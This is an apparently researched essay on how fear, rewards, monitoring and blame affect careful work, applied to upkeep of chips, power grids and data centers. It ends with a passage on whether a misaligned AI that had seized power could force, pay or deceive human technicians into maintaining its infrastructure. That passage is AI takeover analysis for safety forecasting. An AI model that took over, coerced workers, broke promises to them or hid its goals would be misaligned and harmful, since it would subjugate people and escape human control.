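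Across two runs with 40 students each, both threats made students forget more letters and misjudge more numbers, but the effects were modest. By the pooled estimates, a typical student who remembered 85 of 100 letters in the friendly host's rooms would remember about 81 in the screamer's rooms and 83 in the thief's. In the harder second run, the screamer hurt performance mainly in the first half of the session, so students may have got used to him. The thief's threat of taking points, the closest to a fine, did not reliably reduce recall in that run.

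Fear improved performance on a duller task. Robinson, Krimsky and Grillon (2013), in *The impact of induced anxiety on response inhibition*, asked 22 volunteers to press a key whenever an equals sign appeared and to hold back when they saw an O. The O was rare, so people tended to press out of habit. Half of the time, they could receive a mildly painful electric shock at any moment. They correctly held back 79 percent of the time under this threat and 70 percent when safe, a difference of about one and a half slips per person in 18 chances. They were no slower under threat. In later experiments with emotional faces, described in *The impact of induced anxiety on affective response inhibition*, the threat slowed people down without making them more accurate.

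The two results may fit together. According to *Threat of shock increases excitability and connectivity of the intraparietal sulcus*, a threat helps people watch for something in their surroundings but hinders them in keeping information in mind. The proposed reason is that a threatened person has fewer lapses of attention but is also easier to distract. *The impact of anxiety upon cognition*, a review of such experiments, adds that people under threat of shock can repeat a string of digits as well as people who aren't, but have trouble holding on to some items while new ones interfere.

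Fear might therefore keep a technician awake in front of a gauge but make him lose his place while tracing a fault through several connected systems. A hard task may also reduce fear. *Induced-anxiety differentially disrupts working memory in generalized anxiety disorder* (Vytal, Arkin and colleagues, 2016) cites earlier research in which healthy people became less anxious as the task got harder, and their memory held up. The harder version of the mansion game gave no such protection.

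The shocks and the hosts did not depend on how well anyone performed, so the experiments are a good test of fear alone but not of pain as an incentive. A worker who can avoid a beating by getting things right has a reason to concentrate, and that might easily make up for a loss of four letters in a hundred.

Researchers can't ethically frighten people very much, so the strongest evidence comes from military training. Wisén, Larsson and colleagues (2022), in *Is conduct after capture training sufficiently stressful?*, followed 53 Swedish soldiers through about 24 hours of mock captivity. The course was compulsory for 43 of them. Guards shouted at, threatened and degraded the soldiers, and sometimes isolated or hooded them. Their levels of the stress hormone cortisol rose, most of all in a group that had started the exercise short of sleep and food. Several froze during the exercise.

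Even so, the soldiers did no worse on three reaction-time tests than they had the week before, but the tests were simple and were taken after the exercise had ended. *Stress-induced HPA activation in virtual navigation and spatial attention performance* summarizes two studies of mock prison camps that used harder tests. Captives in both did worse on a test of memory for a complicated drawing, and in one of the studies those with the most cortisol did worst. *A systematic review of resilient performance in defence and security settings* reports that in an American exercise with 335 trainees, those who felt detached from what was happening also coped worse with captivity, though this doesn't show that the detachment caused the poor performance.

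Fenoaltea's claim about anxiety therefore holds for some careful work, and probably for more of it as the threat gets stronger. It seems to fail for simple vigilance, which is also part of looking after machines.

### Rewards that are too large

Fenoaltea relied on research about arousal that goes back to 1908, when the psychologists Robert Yerkes and John Dodson gave mice electric shocks for entering the wrong one of two boxes. When the boxes were hard to tell apart, the mice learned fastest with shocks of medium strength. If threats harm careful work by causing too much arousal, a very large reward should do the same damage.

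In *Large Stakes and Big Mistakes*, Ariely, Gneezy and colleagues had 87 residents of a rural Indian town play six games of memory, skill or puzzle-solving for a top prize of 4, 40 or 400 rupees a game. The largest prize was nearly as much as an average person in rural India spent in a month. People playing for 4 or 40 rupees won 35 to 37 percent of the money on offer, while those playing for 400 rupees won 20 percent. The 400-rupee group did worse even at the games that mainly required concentration, which surprised the experimenters. The difference between groups was statistically clear in only three of the six games.

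A second experiment compared effort with care almost directly. Twenty-four students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology did two four-minute tasks. In one they alternately pressed two keys, and in the other they searched grids of numbers for a pair that added up to 10. Each student did both tasks for up to $30 and again for up to $300. With more money at stake, they pressed keys faster but solved fewer grids. The experimenters could check every answer, so poor observation can't explain the drop.

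The result supports Fenoaltea's point about anxiety but weakens his case for rewards, because a prize can also make people too nervous to think. Freedom was about the largest prize a slave could win, but unlike the students, who had four minutes, he usually worked toward it for years and would not lose it over one bad afternoon.

The harm from high stakes may also be smaller than these experiments suggest. In *Cognitive Biases*, Enke, Gneezy and colleagues tested 1,236 students in Nairobi on problems that people commonly get wrong, such as making an estimate that an irrelevant number can sway. When the stakes were very high, students tried harder, taking 40 percent longer to answer, but they did only slightly better or no better.

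### More clocks, more defects

Even workers who aren't threatened may do careless work if their employer counts only their output. In *Testing the Theory of Multitasking*, Hong, Hossain and colleagues (2015) studied 126 workers who assembled clocks, alarms and GPS devices at five firms in southeastern China. The firms inspected the products lightly and didn't trace defects to individual workers. For part of the experiment, workers could earn an output bonus of about 40 percent of their base pay. Inspectors secretly examined every unit and recorded who had made it.

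| Base pay | Change in output with the bonus | Change in defect rate with the bonus |
|---|---|---|
| All workers | +16.2% | +72.4% |
| Flat hourly wage | +29.0% | +97.0% |
| Piece rate | +3.7% | no clear change |

This is what Holmstrom and Milgrom's model predicts when an employer can see quantity but not quality. The bonus changed little for people on piece rates, who were already working near their limit. Those on a flat wage had been taking care without any reward for it, and they took less care once they were paid for speed.

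The firms might still have wanted the bonus. Suppose that before it, workers made 1,000 clocks, 20 of them defective. With the bonus, the same workers would make 1,162, about 40 of them defective. The firm would get about 142 more good clocks and 20 more bad ones, so it would gain unless a bad clock cost it more than about seven good ones bring in. A bad alarm clock probably rarely costs that much, but a badly fitted valve in a power plant could cost far more than seven good ones are worth.

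The trade-off disappeared when management could see quality. Hossain and another of the experimenters, John List, had earlier tried output bonuses in one of the same factories, on tasks where the firm could check the work, and found no loss of quality. They also compared a bonus that workers would earn by meeting a target with one that they would provisionally receive and then lose if they missed it. The threat of losing the bonus, a mild penalty, raised the output of teams by about 1 percent more than the chance of earning it, and did not make workers careless.

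Hong and colleagues also cite an experiment with the referees of an economics journal, who review articles before publication. When the editors paid them to meet a deadline, they sent in their reports much sooner. Their recommendations to the editors, who knew their names, did not get worse, but their anonymous reports to the authors got slightly shorter.

These experiments are good evidence that unseen quality suffers even without fear. They are weaker evidence on coercion because the workers were paid, were free to leave, and could gain or lose only money.

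### Being watched

Studies of electronic monitoring, through software, cameras or sensors, test what happens when employees become easy to watch. Siegel, König and Lazar (2022), in *The impact of electronic monitoring on employees' job satisfaction, stress, performance*, combined results from 70 groups of people. The table gives correlations, which run from −1 to 1. A correlation of 0.1 is weak, because monitoring then accounts for only about 1 percent of the differences between people in the outcome measured.

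| | Correlation of monitoring with stress | Correlation of monitoring with performance |
|---|---|---|
| All studies | 0.11 | −0.01 |
| Laboratory studies | 0.00 | −0.03 |
| Studies in real workplaces | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| Monitoring system gives feedback | 0.27 | 0.05 |
| Monitoring system gives no feedback | −0.02 | −0.02 |

None of the correlations with performance is clearly different from zero, for either quality or quantity. Monitoring had a slight correlation (0.09) with behavior that harms employers, such as wasting resources or working less than agreed, though perhaps firms with badly behaved staff monitor them more. A separate 2022 analysis by Ravid, covering more than 23,000 people, also found more stress and no gain in performance. Ravid told Scientific American that workers find ways around the monitoring, such as occasionally tapping a key while reading a book at lunch. König (2024),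 in *Electronic Monitoring at Work*, likewise judged the overall effect on performance to be neutral.

A camera on its own doesn't punish or reward anyone, so this evidence may count less against the measurement view than it seems to. Barzel's overseer watched in order to act on what he saw, while many monitored employees probably face no consequences for an ordinary lapse. Monitoring might also help more when it covers what matters. *The Invisible Eye*, a study of call centers, reports that call quality was higher when employees were assessed more often.

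Explaining the monitoring also seems to matter. In *The Effects of Digital Surveillance and Managerial Clarity on Performance*, Kala and Lyons (2025) randomly assigned digital surveillance to workers in an online labor market. On average, it made no significant difference to their performance. But workers produced less when the employer introduced or removed surveillance without citing their earlier performance as the reason.

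Some recent experiments compare human supervisors with algorithms. In *Performance consequences of automated workplace control*, Dorner and Fellner-Röhling (2025) had 244 people move sliders on a screen to an exact midpoint. They got an average of 28 out of 50 correct. Another participant profited from each correct slider, and either that participant or an algorithm acting for them could demand a minimum of 4, 13 or 26 correct sliders and withhold all pay from a worker who fell short.

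People did better when a human set the minimum, but not when the algorithm did, and a stricter minimum made no difference. Afterwards, people who had worked under a minimum were less likely to entrust any money to the person who had profited from their work, whether a human or the algorithm had set the minimum. The "algorithm" chose at random, though the workers didn't know that. The experiment doesn't show how people would respond to an AI that understood their work, but it suggests that part of the effect of control comes from knowing that another person chose to impose it.

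Surveys suggest that people dislike being watched by AI even when it is there to protect them. Nikolova (2026), in *Let Me Check on You*, asked 2,172 Dutch adults to judge workplaces that differed only in how they monitored safety. They expected jobs to be less satisfying and less meaningful when AI did the monitoring, with or without a human supervisor. But Deng, Lu and colleagues, in *The power of precision*, found that employees can see algorithmic monitoring as fair, especially when they know how it works. Resentment of monitoring therefore seems to depend a good deal on how employers use it.

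### Mistakes that only the worker knows about

Some mistakes leave no trace that an inspector would find in time. If a mechanic damages a seal while reassembling a pump, the pump may run normally for months. He may be the only person who knows that it needs to be checked again and that the same thing could happen to any pump of that type, so maintenance planners depend on mechanics to tell them.

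Suppose there is a one in five chance that anyone will trace a leak to the mechanic who caused it. If the punishment is 10 whether or not he confesses, he can expect 10 if he confesses and an average of 2 if he keeps quiet, so he keeps quiet. His boss could make confession the safer choice by cutting the punishment for reported mistakes below 2, or by raising the punishment for unreported ones above 50. But the harsher punishment would also fall on mechanics who had not noticed the damage, because the boss can't tell them from the ones who hid it.

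Under a 2001 Danish law, air traffic controllers who reported incidents were protected from punishment and their reports were kept confidential, but those who failed to report could be fined. Controllers filed 980 reports in the first year, up from 15 the year before. The increase is so large that they must have left many incidents unreported before the law, although some of the extra reports probably concerned trivial events that nobody had previously needed to report.

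Since 1976, NASA has run a system where American pilots and mechanics can report safety problems. The aviation regulator first tried to run it itself, but people in the industry were wary of confessing to the body that could take away their licenses. The regulator now normally waives the penalty for an accidental violation if the person reported it to NASA within ten days.

Fear of blame can make a hospital ward look safer than it is, because staff report fewer of their errors. In 1996 the organizational researcher Amy Edmondson compared drug errors across eight hospital units and found more recorded errors in the better-led ones, the opposite of what she expected. An interviewer who didn't know the error figures found that staff in those units talked openly about mistakes, while nurses elsewhere were afraid of getting into trouble. The sample was small, and the study counted only recorded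 errors, so the better-led units may actually have made fewer.

Nuclear regulators take the problem seriously enough to intervene in how managers treat staff. In 1996, after repeated complaints that the Millstone nuclear plant in Connecticut had punished workers for raising safety concerns, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered its owner to fix this and to accept independent oversight of its efforts. The case shows that regulators feared such punishment would discourage reporting, but it doesn't show how many reports the plant lost.

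Managers learn much of what they know about complicated machinery from the people who maintain it. If a coercer punishes the mistakes these workers report, they will soon report fewer, and he may conclude that the threat is working. This complicates the measurement view, which mostly treats what the coercer can see as determined by the job.

### People who cannot leave

These experiments probably understate how much fear harms attention, because nearly everyone in them could have stopped, ethics rules keep the threats mild, and people who can't bear them don't have to sign up. Robinson and colleagues also excluded anyone with a history of psychiatric disorder. Fournier and colleagues dropped 12 of their 92 students for misjudging too many numbers, and some of those may have been the students whom the threat distracted most. In the monitoring studies, stress rose in real workplaces but not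 in laboratories.

The experiments may exaggerate the harm, because the volunteers could do nothing to prevent a shock and had only minutes to get used to the threat. A captive who has learned over several years what gets him beaten might be calmer at his work than a student waiting for a scream, as long as the coercer is predictable.

Experiments with volunteers probably also understate how much work a coercer can force out of people when he can check it. An online worker who resents surveillance can slack off and lose little, but a prisoner who does so may go without food. Monitoring that did not improve office workers' performance might still extract much more work if a coercer punished every lapse it caught.

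Evidence from volunteers is likely to be most misleading about the unchecked part of the job, where it may overstate how much incentives increase defects. The Chinese workers on flat wages took care without extra pay, and the bonus drew away only some of that care. A captive may bring little goodwill to begin with, so a bonus or threat tied to his output might increase defects less, but only because he was already making more of them.

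Coerced workers have the least protection when they report mistakes. If a Danish air traffic controller's employer broke its promise not to punish him for a report, he could turn to the law and the courts or find another job. A technician who can't leave has only the coercer's word, and after one colleague is punished for an honest report, the others will probably keep their next mistakes to themselves.

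## How much of the upkeep of chips, grids and data centers needs care

A technician hunting for an intermittent cooling fault needs judgment at every step, but few of the people who keep AI running do that kind of work all day. Many swap parts, repair power lines or work through checklists. Explanations of coercion differ on which features of a job matter, so it helps to compare tasks on five: whether anyone else can tell how good the work is, how soon a mistake shows, how much damage it does, whether other employers would pay for the skill, and how many people have it.

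### Data centers

When one part of an AI server fails, the whole server stops. Machines in a large training run work in step, so thousands of others may have to wait. *HardwareDx* (Wen, Markowitz and colleagues, 2026) cites an average of one failure every 15 to 18 minutes in a cluster of 100,000 AI chips.

They also describe how Google, where they work, handles repairs. Monitoring software takes the faulty server offline, and it is tested for many hours. Another program then identifies which of more than 100 replaceable parts is probably to blame and gives a technician instructions. If the likely cause is a processor, the technician first takes it out and reconnects it. If the server still fails its tests, the technician replaces the processor, then the motherboard if that doesn't fix it. When several rounds of this don't work, the case goes to an expert.

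The diagnostic program handled 93.9 percent of cases on servers with Nvidia's H100 chips and 82.8 percent on servers with one of Google's own newer chips. The hand-written rules it replaced had handled 83.1 and 72.9 percent. In most repairs, then, the technician does the physical work after software has diagnosed the fault. The next test shows whether the server works, so a supervisor doesn't have to watch the repair.

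Some of a technician's care is harder to check. For example, technicians sometimes record a repair wrongly, and the software learns from those records. It also learned from experts who spent months reviewing old cases and labeling the part that had actually failed.

*Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (2026), a design study for data centers in space, similarly assigns standard swaps to robots and leaves people to handle first-time assembly and rare mechanical, fluid and diagnostic failures. Because human labor in orbit would be extremely expensive, the jobs left to people are a fair guide to which ones engineers find hardest to automate.

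The condition of power and cooling equipment is harder to judge than a server's. Nobody can be sure that a backup generator will start until someone tests it or the grid fails. *Global Data Center Survey 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) found that 56 percent of operators with a recent outage blamed power problems for the most damaging one, though only 85 operators answered that question. The Uptime Institute, a company that certifies data centers, published the survey.

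In Uptime's *Annual outage analysis 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence and Weinschenk, 2026), 92 percent of 220 operators surveyed thought human error had contributed to their significant outages over the past three years, and about three in ten called it a major contributor. Fifty-nine percent listed staff failing to follow procedures among the most common kinds of error, and 36 percent listed incorrect procedures.

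Managers may find it easier to blame their staff than their own planning, and someone who skips a step may have had too little time to do it. But operators usually record a generator that won't start as a power failure, even if a maintenance mistake caused it. Uptime therefore treats human error as a contributing factor and doesn't try to count the outages it caused alone.

The 59 percent matters because following a written procedure seldom takes rare expertise, but it does take attention and enough concern about the result to do the tedious steps. In late 2025, a procedural error during cooling maintenance caused an 11-hour outage that disrupted trading on major financial markets. Much ordinary upkeep therefore needs care even where it needs little judgment. Barzel would add that an overseer can check whether someone followed a list of steps far more easily than whether he thought hard enough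 about a fault.

Data center operators are short of people for both kinds of work. In the Uptime Institute's 2026 survey, 53 percent had trouble finding qualified candidates, up from 46 percent a year earlier. The most common skills gaps were in electrical work and among junior and mid-level operations staff, each at 38 percent. In a separate 2025 Uptime survey, the junior and mid-level jobs also had the highest turnover. These workers have alternatives, and electricians can find work outside data centers.

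### Power grids

Much of the work on a grid is outdoor repair. A line worker needs years of training and can die from one mistake, but an inspector can usually see whether he has rebuilt a line properly. Timothy B. Lee pointed out in his conversation with Cotra that many such jobs have to be done in a particular place. Someone has to climb the pole or work at the mine, so a small group of skilled people living in one town couldn't do them all.

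Protective relays detect a fault, such as a tree touching a line, and signal circuit breakers to cut off the affected equipment. Engineers calculate the settings that determine when each relay acts. A wrong setting may have no effect until the next nearby fault, which could be years away.

WECC oversees the reliability of the grid in western North America. According to its *2024 Misoperations Report* (2025), 4.55 percent of protection operations there in 2024 were misoperations, meaning that the equipment acted when it shouldn't have, acted too slowly or didn't act at all. WECC attributed 57 percent of the misoperations to human error, and wrong settings alone accounted for 41 percent.

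The share of misoperations due to human error varies a good deal between regions. ReliabilityFirst's *2024 Misoperation Performance and Improvement Opportunities* gives 39 percent for a region of the eastern United States, where equipment failure was the larger cause. But misoperations were more common there, at 7.22 percent of operations. Human error therefore caused about 2.8 percent of operations there to go wrong (39 percent of 7.22 percent), compared with 2.6 percent in the west. People in the two regions seem to have been about equally reliable, and the eastern region had more trouble with its equipment.

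These rates leave out wrong settings that no fault has yet exposed. They also don't show how much of the remaining work was difficult, because engineers may have set most relays correctly by following a standard method.

Wrong settings in the west rose from 55 in 2023 to 88 in 2024. WECC suggests this happened because engineers were unfamiliar with newer relays and utilities had lost experienced staff, but it doesn't test either explanation. WECC's *Indicator Dashboard Report Q4 2025* still lists wrong settings as the leading cause at the end of 2025, when the overall rate was 4.3 percent. In Texas the rate rose from 4.6 percent in 2024 to 6.0 percent in 2025, according to Texas RE's *2025 Assessment of Reliability Performance for the Texas Interconnection* (2026).

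A second engineer can catch a wrong relay setting before the relay goes into service, and WECC recommends this kind of peer review, along with standard checks. But reviewers need time as well as expertise, and MRO, which oversees the grid in the middle of the continent, warns that rushed construction schedules can leave too little time for testing.

Mistakes in the upkeep of power plants and transformers can take even longer to show, because the equipment lasts for decades. Utility Dive reports that unplanned outages made North American power plants unavailable 9.2 percent of the time in 2025, by a measure that had rarely passed 8 percent. Most of the increase came from coal plants and one type of gas plant. Most large coal units are more than 40 years old, so the increase may reflect age more than careless maintenance.

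Control-room operators balance supply and demand minute by minute, and much of that work follows written rules. Judgment matters most in situations the rules don't cover. Texas RE describes an incident in which data centers in Virginia suddenly stopped drawing about 1,500 megawatts, a loss of a size and kind that the grid had not historically experienced. Grid conditions are also changing quickly. Renewable sources supplied more than 70 percent of Texas's power in one hour of 2023 and in 163 hours of 2025.

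The US Bureau of Labor Statistics counted roughly 120,000 power-line workers in 2023, but only about 20,000 people who repair substation and relay equipment and about 10,000 who direct the flow of power from control rooms.

### Chip plants

A chip plant, or fab, makes chips on silicon wafers in hundreds of steps over two or three months. Machines already do most of the handling, and fabs have good reason to keep people away from wafers, because a speck of dust can ruin a chip. *Event-Driven Reinforcement Learning Enables Long-Horizon Control in Semiconductor Fabrication* (2026) describes equipment in which robotic arms move wafers between process chambers without exposing them to air.

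People maintain and repair the tools, and the makers of the most complicated ones station their own field engineers at customers' plants. Yield engineers try to raise the yield, the share of finished chips that work. Failure analysts work out why a chip is defective, using test results, microscope images and records of earlier cases. *Intelligent Assistants for the Semiconductor Failure Analysis with LLM-Based Planning Agents* (2025) notes that failure analysts need broad expertise in science and engineering.

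Automation creates demand for skilled people. *Using Natural Language for Human-Robot Collaboration in the Real World* (2025) reports that a manager at Texas Instruments, which was building an $11 billion fab in Utah, asked a local technical college to supply 800 technicians within a year who were trained to program its robots. The dean said this was impossible. The story is secondhand, but it fits the common complaint that fabs can't find enough trained staff.

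Fabs measure wafers at many points during production, so a careless tool adjustment often shows up within days. It is much harder to tell whether a yield engineer is doing his best, because nobody knows how high the yield could have been. A maintenance technician resembles the earlier example of the carpenter whose doors stick, and a yield engineer resembles that of the slave trading for his owner in a distant town.

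Much of what these people know is *tacit knowledge*, know-how that is hard to write down. *The Silicon Leash*, a blog post about AI's dependence on the chip industry, gives the example of a tool that runs slightly hot, which the morning shift corrects for without a written record. According to the post, over 90 percent of the most advanced chips that TSMC of Taiwan made in 2025 worked, compared with about 50 percent of Samsung's, although both companies buy the same machines from ASML, the only company that makes them.

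The yield gap is suggestive, but companies rarely publish their yields, so such figures are mostly outsiders' estimates. The two firms also used different transistor designs for those chips. The post's figure for training is easier to interpret. American engineers for TSMC's fab in Arizona spent 12 to 18 months learning the work in Taiwan, even with teachers who wanted them to succeed.

*Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (2025) explains why expertise takes so long to pass on. People pick up tacit knowledge by working beside someone who has it, and they often need some of it before they can make sense of written instructions. A contract can't fully specify what an expert must teach, so he can cover everything in the manual and withhold whatever else he chooses. The apprentice may not find out for years.

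Chip design has the same problem. *Academia x Industry* (2026) warns that if a chip company disappeared, much of its engineers' knowledge would be lost. Participants in expert workshops described in *Hardware is an AI Ethics Problem* (2026) said that know-how about equipment comes from Asia and that universities seldom teach chip testing because it seems old-fashioned.

Lee asked what would happen if everyone who works in the semiconductor industry vanished, leaving the fabs and textbooks behind. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart production, because thousands of people in Taiwan each know things like which settings keep a particular machine from causing a particular problem. Cotra replied that AI systems might have learned such things from training on the work itself, or might quickly rediscover them by experiment.

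Nobody has run anything like this experiment, and "decades" is Lee's guess. The Arizona engineers' experience shows that learning the work can take a year or more even when the teachers are present and willing. AI Impacts, a research group, estimates that AI chips last about five to seven years. Even if a restart took only ten years, most existing chips would fail before their replacements arrived.

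Some of this know-how is easier to record than the people who have it suppose. *SuSi-RAG* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that answers maintenance questions from past repair records on a Bosch production line. In one example, a welding station keeps producing scrap even after someone replaces the electrodes. A novice might look up electrodes again, while an experienced engineer would check whether the parts were out of position, then the gripper that holds them, then the cylinder that moves the gripper.

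Experts rated the program's answers at 84.1 percent for quality, compared with 44.9 percent for an earlier system. Staff used it 10,664 times over eight months, and experts confirmed errors in 3.75 percent of its answers, though others may have gone unreported. But the production line doesn't make chips, and the records came from people who had already solved the problems. The result provides little evidence about how the program would handle faults that nobody there had seen before.

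### Scoring the tasks

The table compares eight tasks. Apart from the US workforce numbers, the entries are rough judgments, and a particular site could easily differ.

| Task | Can others see how good the work is? | When a mistake shows | What a mistake can cost | Where the skill is useful | Who can do it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swapping server parts | Yes, by testing the server | Hours | A longer repair | Any data center | Many people, after short training |
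| Diagnosing servers that the software can't | Partly, since the repair works or fails | Hours to days | Lost time, sometimes for many servers | Sites with similar hardware | Few |
| Maintaining cooling and backup power | Partly, through tests | Hours to months | An outage of the whole site | Many industries | Many, but employers are short of them |
| Repairing power lines | Mostly, by inspection | Hours to years | Injury or a local outage | Any utility | About 120,000 in the US |
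| Setting protective relays | Only to another specialist | At the next nearby fault | Damaged equipment or a wider outage | Most utilities | Few |
| Running a grid control room | Partly, since weather and luck matter too | Minutes to hours | At worst, a regional blackout | Partly tied to one grid | About 10,000 in the US |
| Maintaining chip-making tools | Mostly, by measuring wafers | Hours to weeks | Ruined wafers and an idle tool | Plants with the same tool | Thousands, some working for the toolmakers |
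| Yield engineering | Hardly at all | Weeks to months | Fewer working chips from each wafer | Largely one plant or process | Few, at a handful of companies |

Swapping server parts is the most like digging a ditch, and yield engineering needs the most care by almost any definition. The jobs in between are more mixed. Relay settings are hard to check, but an engineer who can calculate them could work for most utilities. Tool maintenance is easier to check, but much of the skill is relationship-specific, and Acemoglu and Wolitzky expect coerced workers to avoid learning such skills. The theories would therefore imply different answers about which of these two jobs is harder to force.

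### How large the core of judgment is

Google's figures come closest to measuring the share of work that needs an expert. The software left about 6 percent of cases on the H100 servers to people, and about 17 percent on the newer ones. Hard cases take longer, so they make up a larger share of the labor. If, to use invented numbers, an ordinary repair took one hour of labor and an unsolved case took ten, the unsolved cases would account for about two-fifths of the labor on the H100 servers and two-thirds on the newer ones.

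The share of upkeep that needs care is also larger when the equipment is new. When Nvidia's H200 servers first became generally available, Google's program correctly diagnosed 72 percent of repair jobs, compared with 94 percent for a version trained four months later. An operator would need experts less and less if it kept its machines unchanged, but would keep running into faults that no record covers if it kept building better chips.

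Workforce numbers give a very rough idea of how much grid upkeep needs care. Relay and substation repairers and control-room staff make up about a fifth of the roughly 150,000 people in the three occupations counted above. This share leaves out plant staff and the engineers who calculate relay settings, and it treats all line work as simple, though restoring a damaged line in a storm is not.

Nobody seems to have made a comparable estimate for fabs. The Semiconductor Industry Association put the whole US chip workforce at about 345,000 in 2023, but that includes designers. Lee suspects that fabs have already automated most of their routine tasks and still need people mainly because machines break. If he is right, judgment makes up a larger share of the human work there than in a data center. People in fabs are left with the diagnosis because robots have taken over the handling. Google's data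 centers still need people for the handling, but software does most of the diagnosis.

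## Could an AI compel people to do this upkeep?

An AI that took power before robots could do this work would depend on the people who do it now. Cotra writes in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, that AI systems might take over the world and keep control of it while still needing people for key physical tasks. If the AI were misaligned and the technicians didn't want to serve it, it would have much the same problem as the slaveowners and camp managers. But it could watch people more closely than they did, and it might know more about the work than the workers.

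### How long an AI would need people

Cotra's test for a self-sufficient AI population is whether it could keep copying itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. The AI systems would have to keep the power plants running, mine quartz, make it into chips and build the robots that do this work. The test depends on what they already do as well as what they could do. If people still maintained the power plants because nobody had handed over the job, the AI systems might lose their electricity before they had enough robots to take over.

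In January 2026 Cotra thought that such a population might exist within five years and more likely than not would within ten. Lee told her he put the chance of it happening within 20 years below 10 percent. His median guess was 50 years, and he saw a 10 or 20 percent chance that it would never happen.

They disagree mostly about robots. Factories already make thousands of humanoid robots, but the robots are not very useful. Cotra thinks this is mainly because the software controlling them is too weak, which better AI would fix. Lee thinks their hands are far worse than human hands and that they break too often. Even with good software, a robot isn't worth having if its elbow motor wears out after a week.

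If Cotra is right, and factories make 10,000 adequate robots this year and double their output every year, they would make more than a million a year after seven years and more than ten million a year after ten. Lee doesn't think adequate robots are close, and he expects it to take 10 to 20 years to get from a good prototype to 100 million cheap, reliable robots.

These forecasts indicate how long compulsion would have to work. An AI that needed technicians for three years could rely on the skills they already had. Over 50 years, nearly all of today's technicians would retire, and the AI would have to get young people to learn the trades. Acemoglu and Wolitzky expect coerced workers to avoid learning skills that are useful mainly to their coercer.

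An AI might not know when it had stopped needing people. Cotra expects a period in which robots do most of the work, people do a few jobs, and it is unclear how hard those people would be to replace. AI Impacts argues that an AI would have to try running its own supply chain before it could be confident of doing so. An AI practicing chip manufacturing would probably be easier to notice than one deceiving people about its goals.

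### Why force might fail

AI Impacts also suggests that an AI could enslave or perfectly persuade the people with the skills it needs until it had learned those skills itself, but only if it got all of them to cooperate. That seems harder than winning over a small, chosen group, because the people who make chips and keep the grid running are spread around the world.

How much harder depends on how many of them are irreplaceable. Suppose a plant can't run without ten particular specialists, and each has a 95 percent chance of cooperating, whatever the others do. The chance that all ten cooperate is about 60 percent. If the plant needs fifty such specialists, the chance that they all cooperate is about 8 percent. But if any eight of the ten are enough, the chance that enough cooperate is about 99 percent. The argument is therefore strong for yield engineers, who may each know something that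 nobody else does, and weak for people who swap server parts.

These jobs also depend on technicians volunteering information. A technician has to report odd noises and admit when he may have damaged a seal, and punishment gives him a reason to keep quiet about both. To get better chips, and not just keep its old ones running, an AI would also need people who try to solve unfamiliar faults.

If force fails for these reasons, the AI would have to offer technicians something they wanted and convince them that it would deliver. Many slaves worked for years toward a promised freedom. Technicians would have little reason to trust such a promise from an AI that is working toward doing without people, because it would lose its reason to keep the promise once it no longer needed them. If there is a 10 percent chance each year that it reaches this point and stops honoring its promises, a reward worth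 100 in ten years is worth about 35 to a technician today. The AI could avoid the problem by paying technicians as they worked, and it might keep its promises anyway if it wanted other people to trust it.

A reader of the AI Impacts post objected that it didn't consider how an AI would try to solve these difficulties, and so overlooked obvious partial fixes. That seems fair. For example, an AI might reduce its need for experts by keeping the same machines running for years without upgrading them.

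### Why force might work

The opposing case is that an AI would do the thinking and leave people only the physical part of the work, as in Cotra's example of unskilled workers wearing cameras and earpieces. Instead of hunting for a cooling fault, a technician would open the panel he is told to open and hold a probe where he is told.

If this succeeded, the main objections to force would be much weaker. Fenoaltea thought fear spoiled judgment, but workers would no longer need much judgment. A camera on every worker could provide the constant supervision that Barzel's overseer could not. Workers also could not obstruct the work by avoiding learning a specialized skill, because the AI would already have it. The job would become more like digging a ditch, which people can be forced to do under all these theories.

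Lee doubts that people would put up with this. He also thinks the small captive workforce that worries Cotra is unlikely to exist. If a thousand human bodies were enough, he argues, an AI could get by with poor robots that broke down every week, repairing or replacing them as needed. It would need people only while the robots were too few or too clumsy, and he thinks it would then need tens of millions.

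Cotra imagines millions of robots doing most of the work and a few thousand people doing the rest. Forcing a few thousand people to work would take far fewer guards than forcing millions. German planners wanted one guard for every five prisoners who built rockets, and at that rate 20 million workers would need 4 million guards. An AI could do most of the surveillance itself, but surveillance alone would not stop workers from leaving. An AI without enough robots to maintain power lines might not have enough to guard people either, though guarding may be easier to automate. Until it had enough robots, it would need human enforcers, who expected rewards in Athens and in the German camps.

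### Why force might be unnecessary

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who founded the AI Futures Project, described something close to Cotra's example, but with paid workers, to the interviewer Luisa Rodriguez in September 2025. He expects superintelligent AI to start by hiring millions of people to build things and work in its factories. Unskilled people would take instructions through their phones, becoming what he called "moist robots". The AI or its owner would also buy car factories, or partner with them, and convert them to make robots, because cars and robots use similar parts.

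Paying workers would not be very expensive. If an AI needed 20 million workers and paid each $50,000 a year, the total would be $1 trillion a year, or roughly 1 percent of world output. Most of these people already do the work for pay, and many would probably continue as long as their wages arrived and could still buy things. Persuasion could replace some of the pay. The rebels in Uganda won the loyalty of a third of their youngest captives, at least for a time, and free people earning a good living from an AI would need less convincing.

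Wages are a weak incentive unless they can buy something. Wages that bought food did more for output in the Vorkuta coal camps than camp money did at Auschwitz. An AI that paid its workers would need working farms, shops and transport, and would depend on many more people than those who maintain its machines. A violent takeover might disrupt all of these.

We also can't infer much about an AI's intentions from the fact that it pays workers. Kokotajlo expects AI takeover and human extinction by default, because the AI could pursue its goals better without people. In that case, it would pay wages only until robots could do the work.

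### Whether instructions can replace skill

Both the head cameras and Kokotajlo's phones would work only if an AI could talk an unskilled person through a skilled job. Several recent trials test this, though mostly in medicine, biology and everyday tasks.

The results are good for short tasks with an obvious end point. In *Towards Effective Human-in-the-Loop Assistive AI Agents* (2025), Bellos, Li and colleagues had 12 students make tea, prepare snacks and apply a tourniquet, sometimes with a headset that guided and monitored them, and sometimes with paper instructions or only the task's name and goal. In *Toward Self-Repairing Ubiquitous Robots Using Goal-Oriented Agentic AI in Human-Robot Interactions* (2026), an AI guided 20 people through a small electrical repair on a robot, and a lamp showed whether the repair had worked.

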